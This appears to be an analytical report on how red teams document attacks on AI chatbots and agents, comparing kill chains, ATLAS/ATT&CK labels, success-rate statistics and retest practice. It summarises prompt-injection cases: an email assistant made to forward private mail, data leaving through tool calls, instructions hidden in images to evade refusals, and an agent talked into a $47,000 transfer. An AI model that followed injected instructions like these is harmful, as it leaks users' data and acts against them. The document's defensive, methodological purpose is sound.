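The Japanese guide assigns the two reports to different authors. The red team writes the results report, which gives the date and time of the test, the preconditions, the routes into the system, the scenarios and the points checked. For each successful attack it adds:

- the intent of the attack
- the actual inputs and responses
- the reason the team counted it as a success
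- the risk to the system
- whether the system's operators noticed
- possible remedies

Other people involved with the system then check the report for factual errors. The annex tells the red team to concentrate on facts at this point and leave the business impact for later. If the team finds a serious and urgent weakness, it tells the people concerned immediately, without waiting for the report.

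The managers who develop and provide the system write the final report. They estimate how likely a successful attack is, what it would cost the business, and whether staff could respond properly. This division of work is sensible because a red team rarely knows what an hour without the chatbot would cost. But the managers are also judging how serious their own system's failures are, and senior management may see only their version. If senior management also receives the factual report, they can compare the two.

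The entry on whether operators noticed the attack is valuable, and no commonly used kill chain has a stage for it. But in step 4, the team may ask colleagues to switch off monitoring or ignore alerts during the test. In that case, "not detected" doesn't show whether operators would normally notice the attack, so the report has to record whether monitoring was on and whether staff were told to ignore alerts.

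The advice on evidence suits a chatbot better than an agent. For manual tests, the institute recommends recording the testers' inputs as they are sent to the system and taking screenshots of the model's output after a successful attack. As *Silent Egress* showed, a screenshot of an agent's answer can miss data that leaves through a tool call. The institute also asks for traces that show the attack succeeded. These could include the tool calls, but the team has to know to look for them.

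### What a stage name leaves out

Tests of a language model are difficult to repeat. The Japan AI Safety Institute attributes this to the model, which can give different outputs for identical inputs, and to the constantly changing environment around the system. The result of an attack might therefore be different in a later test. A statement such as "The attack reached the hijack stage" describes one run on one day, and readers need several other facts to repeat the attack or judge how much it matters.

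**Model and system version.** Many companies use a language model run by another company, which can update the model without changing the product's name. If an engineer repeats an attack after an update and it fails, the new model may have resisted it, or the result may have differed by chance. If the report records the version, the engineer can at least test the same model again, as long as the provider still offers it. The application also has versions, and in a system that uses retrieval, the documents change from day to day.

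**Configuration.** *Reporting and Communication*, an unofficial handbook for testers, compares a finding that nobody can repeat to a hallucination by the red team. Its two examples of missing information are the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the temperature, which controls how much the model's word choices vary. At a low temperature the model tends to give the same response to the same prompt, so ten identical results are weaker evidence about other settings than they seem. The handbook is a weak source on what red teams do in practice, but engineers would plainly need both details to repeat a finding.

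The Japanese guide has teams collect this information early. The annex's planning list for step 3 includes the model, its standing instructions, its settings, any further training and the existing defences. The list of contents for the results report in step 12 includes only "preconditions", without naming any of these items, so a team that followed it literally could leave out the model's version.

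This part of the report should also identify the test environment, which the guide classifies as live, staging (a copy that imitates the live system for testing) or development. An attack on a staging copy with made-up documents doesn't establish that the live system would expose real ones.

**Permissions.** Readers need a record of the assistant's permissions and failed tool calls to tell why an attack failed. If the attack on the email assistant fails in eight of ten runs, the model may have ignored the hostile message eight times, or it may have followed the message in all ten runs but lacked permission in eight to open the folder it chose. In the second case, the company's access limits stopped the attack, and a routine change to them could make it succeed far more often.

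The institute tells teams to decide in advance how many times to run each attack, but its list for the results report doesn't include that number. Readers need it most when every attempt failed, because an attack that works 5% of the time has about a one in five chance of failing 30 times in a row. "The attack failed" could therefore describe a system that resists the attack or one where it sometimes works.

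The reported success rate also depends on which attempts the team counts. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* says its product counts only attacks that receive a valid response. If a tester sends 100 attacks, 60 receive a valid response and 12 succeed, the success rate is 20% under that rule but 12% counting all attacks. The 20% figure is better for judging how the system behaves when it responds, while the 12% figure is closer to what an attacker would experience.

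**How the team judged success.** For the email assistant, success could mean that the model wrote a tool call, that the mail software sent a message, or that a private message reached the attacker's address. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, from the testing-software company Promptfoo, estimates that differences in test prompts and in what counts as an attempt or a success can shift the rate by 50 percentage points or more. That estimate concerns jailbreaks, where success is often a matter of opinion. Data exposure is easier to verify, but only if the team checks whether the data reached the attacker.

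Oathout and colleagues advise teams to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. Otherwise, testers can adjust the definition to fit the outputs they have seen, even if they don't intend to mislead.

Many teams use another model to judge the outputs, and its errors affect the reported success rate. The measures in OWASP's draft include recall, the share of real cases that a check catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of runs. With a judge that has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the measured success rate would be 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of those successes would be false positives. For rare attacks, a person should check the runs marked as successes before the rate goes into a report.

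**Whether a retest confirmed the fix.** The Japanese guide calls for records partly so that testers can repeat the attack after the repair. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists a retest as the last step. One repeat is not enough with a language model. If an attack worked in 20% of runs before the repair, a single repeat would fail 80% of the time even if the repair did nothing. It would take 14 failures in a row to bring the probability of such a streak under an ineffective repair below 5%.

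Under OWASP's draft, successful attacks become regression tests, which run automatically whenever developers change the software. These tests are good at catching fixes that stop working after an update, but they are much less informative about new attacks, because developers can block the stored attack without removing the weakness behind it. A report should therefore state whether the retest used only the original attack or also variations on it.

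### Public and restricted versions

A results report that follows the Japanese guide contains the actual inputs, the system's responses and a description of weaknesses that the company may not have fixed yet. The institute requires strict security measures to prevent disclosure of the report and reduce the risk that attackers will use it. The organisation must also protect test records under its rules for confidential documents. The institute gives a similar warning about outside testers, who may handle internal information.

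The institute also explains that findings which cause no immediate damage need care, because a weakness that only exposes how a system works can help an attacker carry out a further attack. Microsoft found the same in its tests of agents. The need for care conflicts with reproducibility, since an engineer repeating an attack needs facts that an attacker would also want, such as the standing instructions and the list of defences.

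Neither guide appears to set out a format for a public summary. NeuralTrust mentions versions of the results for executives, engineers and compliance staff, who all work for the company or check on it. The Japanese guide's chapter on reporting covers only readers inside the organisation and the experts it consults. Still, the annex's risk scenarios are a fair example of what a team can publish. A reader can learn from R-2 who might attack the chatbot, through which part and with what result, but not how to carry out the attack.

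The same approach would work for the email assistant:

| Subject | Restricted report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The full hostile message | An email from an outsider with no account |
| System | Exact versions, standing instructions and settings | Type of product, and the version once the company has repaired it |
| Permissions | Every tool and access right | Those the attack used |
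| Steps | The full procedure and logs | The stages in order |
| Result | Inputs, outputs and tool calls for each run | Successes, attempts and the definition of success |
| Repair | The change to the software, and known gaps | The type of defence, and the result of the retest |

A summary like this can be short, as in this example with invented numbers: "An email from an outsider led the assistant to forward private messages in 12 of 50 runs. The assistant could read the whole mailbox and send mail without asking the user. We counted a run as a success only if a private message reached our test address. The assistant now asks the user before sending mail to a new address, and the attack failed in 50 further runs."

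A company with a similar assistant would then know which two permissions to check and which defence to consider. It could also compare the counts with those from its own tests if it used the same definition of success. It couldn't repeat the attack, so it would have to trust the red team's account of those 50 runs. An independent reviewer with access to the restricted report could check that account for everyone else, as long as the team had kept the logs.

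## How far the structures make findings comparable

A reader can compare two findings from different red teams only if both reports record the same facts and use the same words for them. But the published structures leave out different facts, and several use the same word for different events.

### The structures side by side

The table compares the structures on the four parts of a complete attack description, and on order, actor, weakness and evidence. "None" means the structure has no set place for that information, although a writer could still mention it.

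| Structure | Input | Changed behaviour | Action | Data exposure | Order | Actor | Weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's record | Technique or procedure | Technique or procedure | Procedure or impact | Impact | Free text in the procedure | Yes | Yes | None |
| NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain | Poison | Hijack | Impact | Impact | Stages | None | None | None |
| Promptware kill chain | Initial access | Privilege escalation, if there is a jailbreak | Lateral movement or actions on objective | Actions on objective | Stages | None | None | None |
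| *Silent Egress* chain | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Steps | None | The mechanism between steps | Success rates |
| ATLAS case study | A step | A step | A step | A step | Numbered steps; Attack Flow adds dependencies | Yes | None | Exercise label and maturity levels |
| Academic OpenClaw chain | Initial access | Context manipulation | Execution | Impact | Stages | None | The part of the system | None |
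| Japanese results report | Actual inputs | Actual responses | None | Risk to the system | Written procedure | In the risk scenario | Yes | Inputs, responses and logs |
| OWASP's draft requirements | None | None | None | Impact | None | None | None | Measured success rates |

No structure has a set place for all eight. NVIDIA's stages and the promptware stages, for example, have no entry for the attacker or the weakness.

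Suppose one red team uses Microsoft's form to report an attack on an email assistant, and another uses NVIDIA's stages to report a similar attack. A reader could compare the impacts and probably the inputs, but couldn't tell whether the second attacker needed an account on the system or whether the two attacks exploited the same weakness.

Only *Silent Egress*, the ATLAS cases and the academic chain separate the tool call from both the model's changed behaviour and the loss of data.

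The evidence entries record different kinds of information, so a reader can't use them to rank findings. A success rate shows how often an attack worked in one test. An ATLAS maturity level shows whether anyone has used a technique before, and a log lets someone check a single run.

### One event under several names

Red teams also file the same event under different headings.

| | Microsoft's 2025 record | MITRE's OpenClaw report | Promptware chain | NVIDIA's chain |
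|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Defense evasion | Execution | Initial access | Poison |
| Reconnaissance | Before entry, by scanning, in the video case | Not listed | After entry, through the model | Before entry, by the attacker |
| Privilege escalation | Wider rights on a server, in the video case | Escape from the agent's closed environment | A jailbreak | No such stage |

The first row includes a conflict within one catalogue. In a case study, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused text requests for illegal content, but often complied when the instructions were in the image. They recorded this as prompt injection, with its ATLAS number, under defense evasion, whereas MITRE lists the ATLAS technique of the same name under execution.

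Both choices of tactic are reasonable, because Microsoft's team wanted to get past a refusal, while the OpenClaw attackers wanted the agent to take an action. But a count of attacks by tactic will put these two prompt injections in different categories. In the promptware chain, the attack on the image model would cover two stages, initial access and privilege escalation.

A conversion table between frameworks would help with differences in wording, but not with differences in where stages begin and end. NVIDIA's poison stage is complete once hostile content sits where the model could read it. For Brodt and colleagues, initial access is complete only when the content has entered the model's input. If an attacker posts hostile text on a forum and the application stores it but never retrieves it, the attack has reached NVIDIA's second stage but has not completed the first promptware stage.

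Reconnaissance is even harder to convert, because the two chains use the word for different work done by different parties. Microsoft's three-step operation doesn't fit neatly into either chain, because the red team used prompt injections for reconnaissance. Its reconnaissance came after a first injection and before the main one.

"Privilege escalation" is probably the most misleading label for an engineer, because the fix might be in the model's refusals, the container or, in the academic OpenClaw chain, the rules for approving commands. If a company added up the "privilege escalation" findings from all these sources, the total would have no clear meaning.

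### When the framework itself changes

Labels can also change between versions of a single framework. On 28 April 2026, MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK, which split the enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. A red team that reported the same attack in March and again in June could have labelled it with different tactics. A chart of findings by tactic would make it look as if Defense Evasion had stopped in the spring and two new problems had appeared.

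*CTI-Rationale*, a set of 100 public threat reports that experts labelled with ATT&CK version 18.1, gives an idea of how many labels the split affects. Defense Evasion accounts for 395 of the set's 1,741 labels, or 23%, more than any other tactic.

Updating an old finding is fairly easy if it names the technique, because MITRE publishes lists of changes between versions, including a machine-readable one. If the finding gives only the tactic, someone has to reread the account of the attack and decide which of the two new tactics applies. That may be impossible if the only account is a public summary that leaves out the procedure.

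Other changes are simpler. Version 19 of ATT&CK withdrew nine techniques from the part that covers industrial control systems and gave the replacement for each. MITRE can also restore a technique, as it did in October 2026 with a mobile technique that had last appeared in version 11.

Coverage percentages also change as ATT&CK grows. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the detection rules of three commercial security products as they stood in October 2022. Carbon Black's rules covered 105 of the 191 techniques in ATT&CK version 11, or 55%. The October 2026 version has 227 techniques, so even if MITRE had kept all 105 and the product had not changed, its coverage would now be 46%.

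Recording the framework version takes one sentence and shows the reader which definitions the writer used and which list of changes to consult. For example, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, specifies ATT&CK version 14 at the start of its technical details.

Combining results is risky when reports don't state which version of a framework they used. *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 datasets that link threat reports or attack descriptions to ATT&CK, and found six versions in use, from 7.0 to 15.1. Stating the version makes such differences visible, but someone still has to convert the labels. It doesn't resolve conflicts between frameworks or differences in how two analysts read the same definition.

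### Whether two people choose the same label

Researchers have tested that last problem fairly often for ATT&CK, by having two people label the same text. Many report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two people agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most sentences don't describe any given technique. If two analysts each marked a technique in 5% of sentences at random, they would agree on 90.5% of sentences. Raw agreement of 90% would therefore give a kappa slightly below 0.

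*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) used the 2,076 sentences in the summaries of 83 reports on real break-ins. The annotators left out sub-techniques, which made the task easier. Their mean kappa across 114 techniques was 0.68, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. But 49 of the techniques fell below the study's quality threshold of 0.7, so some labels are much more dependable than others.

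Agreement was slightly higher in *CTI2TTP* (2026), with a kappa of 0.76 on its new set of labelled sentences. The annotators often disagreed when a sentence only implied a technique, for instance by describing the effect of persistence without the mechanism. A red team knows the mechanism, so it can avoid some of this disagreement by stating it.

These figures leave out the difficulty of deciding which events in a report deserve a label. In *CTI-Rationale*, the two experts reached a kappa of 0.86 on techniques, but only for mappings that both had made. The average overlap between the sets of techniques they chose for a paragraph was 0.42, where 1 would mean identical sets.

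Della Penna and colleagues found the same pattern. Agreement between their two annotators was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, across reports on one group of attackers. In one of those reports, the first annotator made 22 annotations and the second made 19. They marked the same text 9 to 12 times, depending on how the researchers matched the passages, and in 6 to 9 of those cases they also chose the same technique. Experts seem to agree fairly well on what to call an action that both have marked, but they often mark different actions. Two red teams could therefore list quite different techniques for the same attack without either making an obvious mistake.

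Beginners do much worse. In *How Hard Is It to Speak ATT&CK?* (Savchenko, 2025), 44 computer science students in three groups reconstructed attacks from digital traces. They recognised about 80% of the attackers' procedures but misclassified about two thirds when mapping them to techniques. These were small classroom exercises, so the figure is a poor guide to professional red teams, but it suggests that understanding an attack and labelling it are separate skills.

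Calling a procedure "misclassified" also assumes that it has one right label. FAU's *Help us understand how ATT&CK techniques are interpreted in practice* invites practitioners to a larger study that Savchenko helps to run. It states that there are no strictly correct answers and treats variation as a normal part of using ATT&CK.

Professional products can label the same threat differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malware, that at least two sets of detection rules mentioned by name. The vendors had labelled them in "equally-valid but inconsistent ways", and had assigned different techniques and tactics to some rules that detected overlapping behaviour. An analyst could reach different conclusions about one threat depending on which product the company had bought.

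One likely cause is the number of options. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) describes manual mapping to ATT&CK as its hardest task, since each behaviour could belong to any of 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques. The researchers used the broader technique when a report lacked the evidence for a sub-technique. This rule is sound, but a difference between two labels may then reflect how much the writers disclosed. In MITRE's training material (2024), the last step of mapping is to compare results with other analysts, and a red team could do this before it publishes.

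The closest evidence on AI systems comes from *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026). Two of its authors independently sorted 100 security advisories into OWASP's ten risks for language model applications, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.76. Sorting advisories into ten categories with a detailed guideline is much simpler than mapping a whole attack. The study also tested a list of risks, so it provides no evidence about stages.

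No study appears to have directly tested red-team reports on AI systems. The studies above measure whether the people who assign labels agree, but a product team could still misunderstand a finding that every expert labelled the same way.

In *CTI-HAL*, Della Penna and colleagues tested how well a language model, rather than a human reader, could identify the techniques in threat reports. They used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed techniques and wrongly identified ones, was 61% on a set with reports of up to about 2,000 words and 77% on a set with reports of up to about 800. Shorter reports were easier for that model, though current models may have less trouble with long ones.

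### What equal labels hide

Attacks with the same label may have little in common, even when people agree on the label. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) discusses this problem in charts where security teams colour each ATT&CK technique green if they can detect it. Two organisations can colour the same technique green while one detects far more than the other.

Feffer, who works at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, adds a level of detail between the technique and the procedure called the implementation, which is one distinct way of carrying out a technique. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows through a scripting tool, a command-line program or a direct change to the system's registry. All three are the same technique in ATT&CK, but they leave different traces. If analysts know of eight implementations of a technique and a company's rules detect two,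 its coverage is 2/8.

The method also scores each detection on robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to evade, and precision, which is how well it separates attacks from ordinary activity. A rule that looks for one file name may be precise but easy to evade.

The score depends on how complete the catalogue of implementations is. If analysts later discover two more implementations, a score of 2/8 becomes 2/10. MITRE built the catalogue with help from a language model, using ATT&CK's own examples and an existing library of tests. Feffer reports no error rate for it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since applied the approach to 144 detection rules for Windows and to the known behaviour of Volt Typhoon, the group in CISA's advisory. It found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in which implementations a company detects.

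This work concerns detection on conventional computers, but findings about AI have the same problem. MITRE's OpenClaw report applies one ATLAS technique, exfiltration through an agent's tools, to tools for email, messaging, reading and writing files, and running commands. One finding with this label could describe an assistant that forwards a message, and another could describe an agent that runs a command to send out files. Requiring approval for email would fix the first but not the second. The label also doesn't show how much data left or how often the attack worked.

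Two findings with the same label are therefore worth comparing, but they may differ in severity or need different repairs. Findings with different labels may still be the same, as the vendors' rules for the same threats show.

### More stages and worse attacks

An attack with five stages isn't necessarily worse than one with three, as the promptware cases show. In November 2024, someone used messages to get Freysa, an AI agent, to transfer $47,000 from the cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. Brodt and colleagues list only three stages for this attack, which they call the first real financial impact of promptware.

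Their ranking of outcomes also supports this. They consider running the attacker's code on a machine the most severe class of outcome, partly because it can start a second, conventional attack. An attack on the coding agent Devin reached that outcome in three stages, whereas the Morris II email worm, a demonstration by researchers, had five stages and ended in data theft and spam.

The number of stages in an attack is only a partial guide to its severity. Some stages make an attack worse. Persistence gives the attacker more time, and when hostile text spreads to other people's assistants, one injection can compromise many systems. But reconnaissance raises the count without doing harm itself, and a jailbreak may be counted only because the model had refusals to overcome.

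Every step an attacker needs can fail, so a short attack may be more urgent to fix than a longer one with the same outcome. To rank findings, a reader needs the permissions, the outcome and the success rate, and the number of stages can't replace any of them.

### One common scheme or several

An obvious remedy for conflicting names and gaps in the records is for everyone to use one scheme. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, because ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each cover only part of the problem and companies have to piece together partial guidance. Cisco's framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, along with 25 categories of harmful content.

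The strongest argument for a common scheme is that real attacks cross the boundaries between existing schemes. An attacker might use one prompt injection both to get past content filters and to take private data. If a security team and a safety team record the two parts in separate schemes, nobody may see that they belong to one attack. A common scheme would also let a company add up findings from several red teams, and its engineers would need to learn only one set of terms.

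Cisco's own evidence for the framework is weak. Chang and colleagues rated their framework and the existing ones on seven dimensions, and gave only their own a "yes" on all seven. They gave ATLAS a "no" for systems with several agents or tools, although MITRE had added techniques for agents and their tools three months earlier. Cisco also sells AI security products, so it gains if customers adopt its terms.

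The framework also adds to the conflicting names by placing direct prompt injection under an objective called "goal hijacking", a term none of the other structures uses. It assigns each technique to one objective, although Chang and colleagues accept that techniques often support several. Two analysts who interpret an attacker's purpose differently could still classify the same attack differently, as they do with ATT&CK.

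The main argument for keeping several schemes, made by McHugh, is that they are used to answer different questions. Some classify the threat, some classify the ways attackers evade defences, others follow an operation over time, and one rates how hard a phishing email is for people to spot. A single form covering all of this would be long, and much of it would be empty for any one finding. The maintainers of OpenClaw need to know which component to repair, while a manager choosing between products needs success rates from comparable tests.

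Virkud and colleagues found ATT&CK useful for explaining what an attacker did. Companies also use the share of ATT&CK techniques a product covers as a security score, but that share is a poor measure of security. When the researchers removed rules for low and medium risks, coverage in the three products they studied fell from between 48% and 55% to about 25%.

Separate schemes are easier to justify for a report's structure than for its vocabulary. Teams can arrange the facts differently for engineers and managers and still use the same technique numbers. Those numbers are useful even when people apply them inconsistently. Virkud and colleagues found that vendors label the same threats differently, and they could make that comparison only because all the vendors used ATT&CK.
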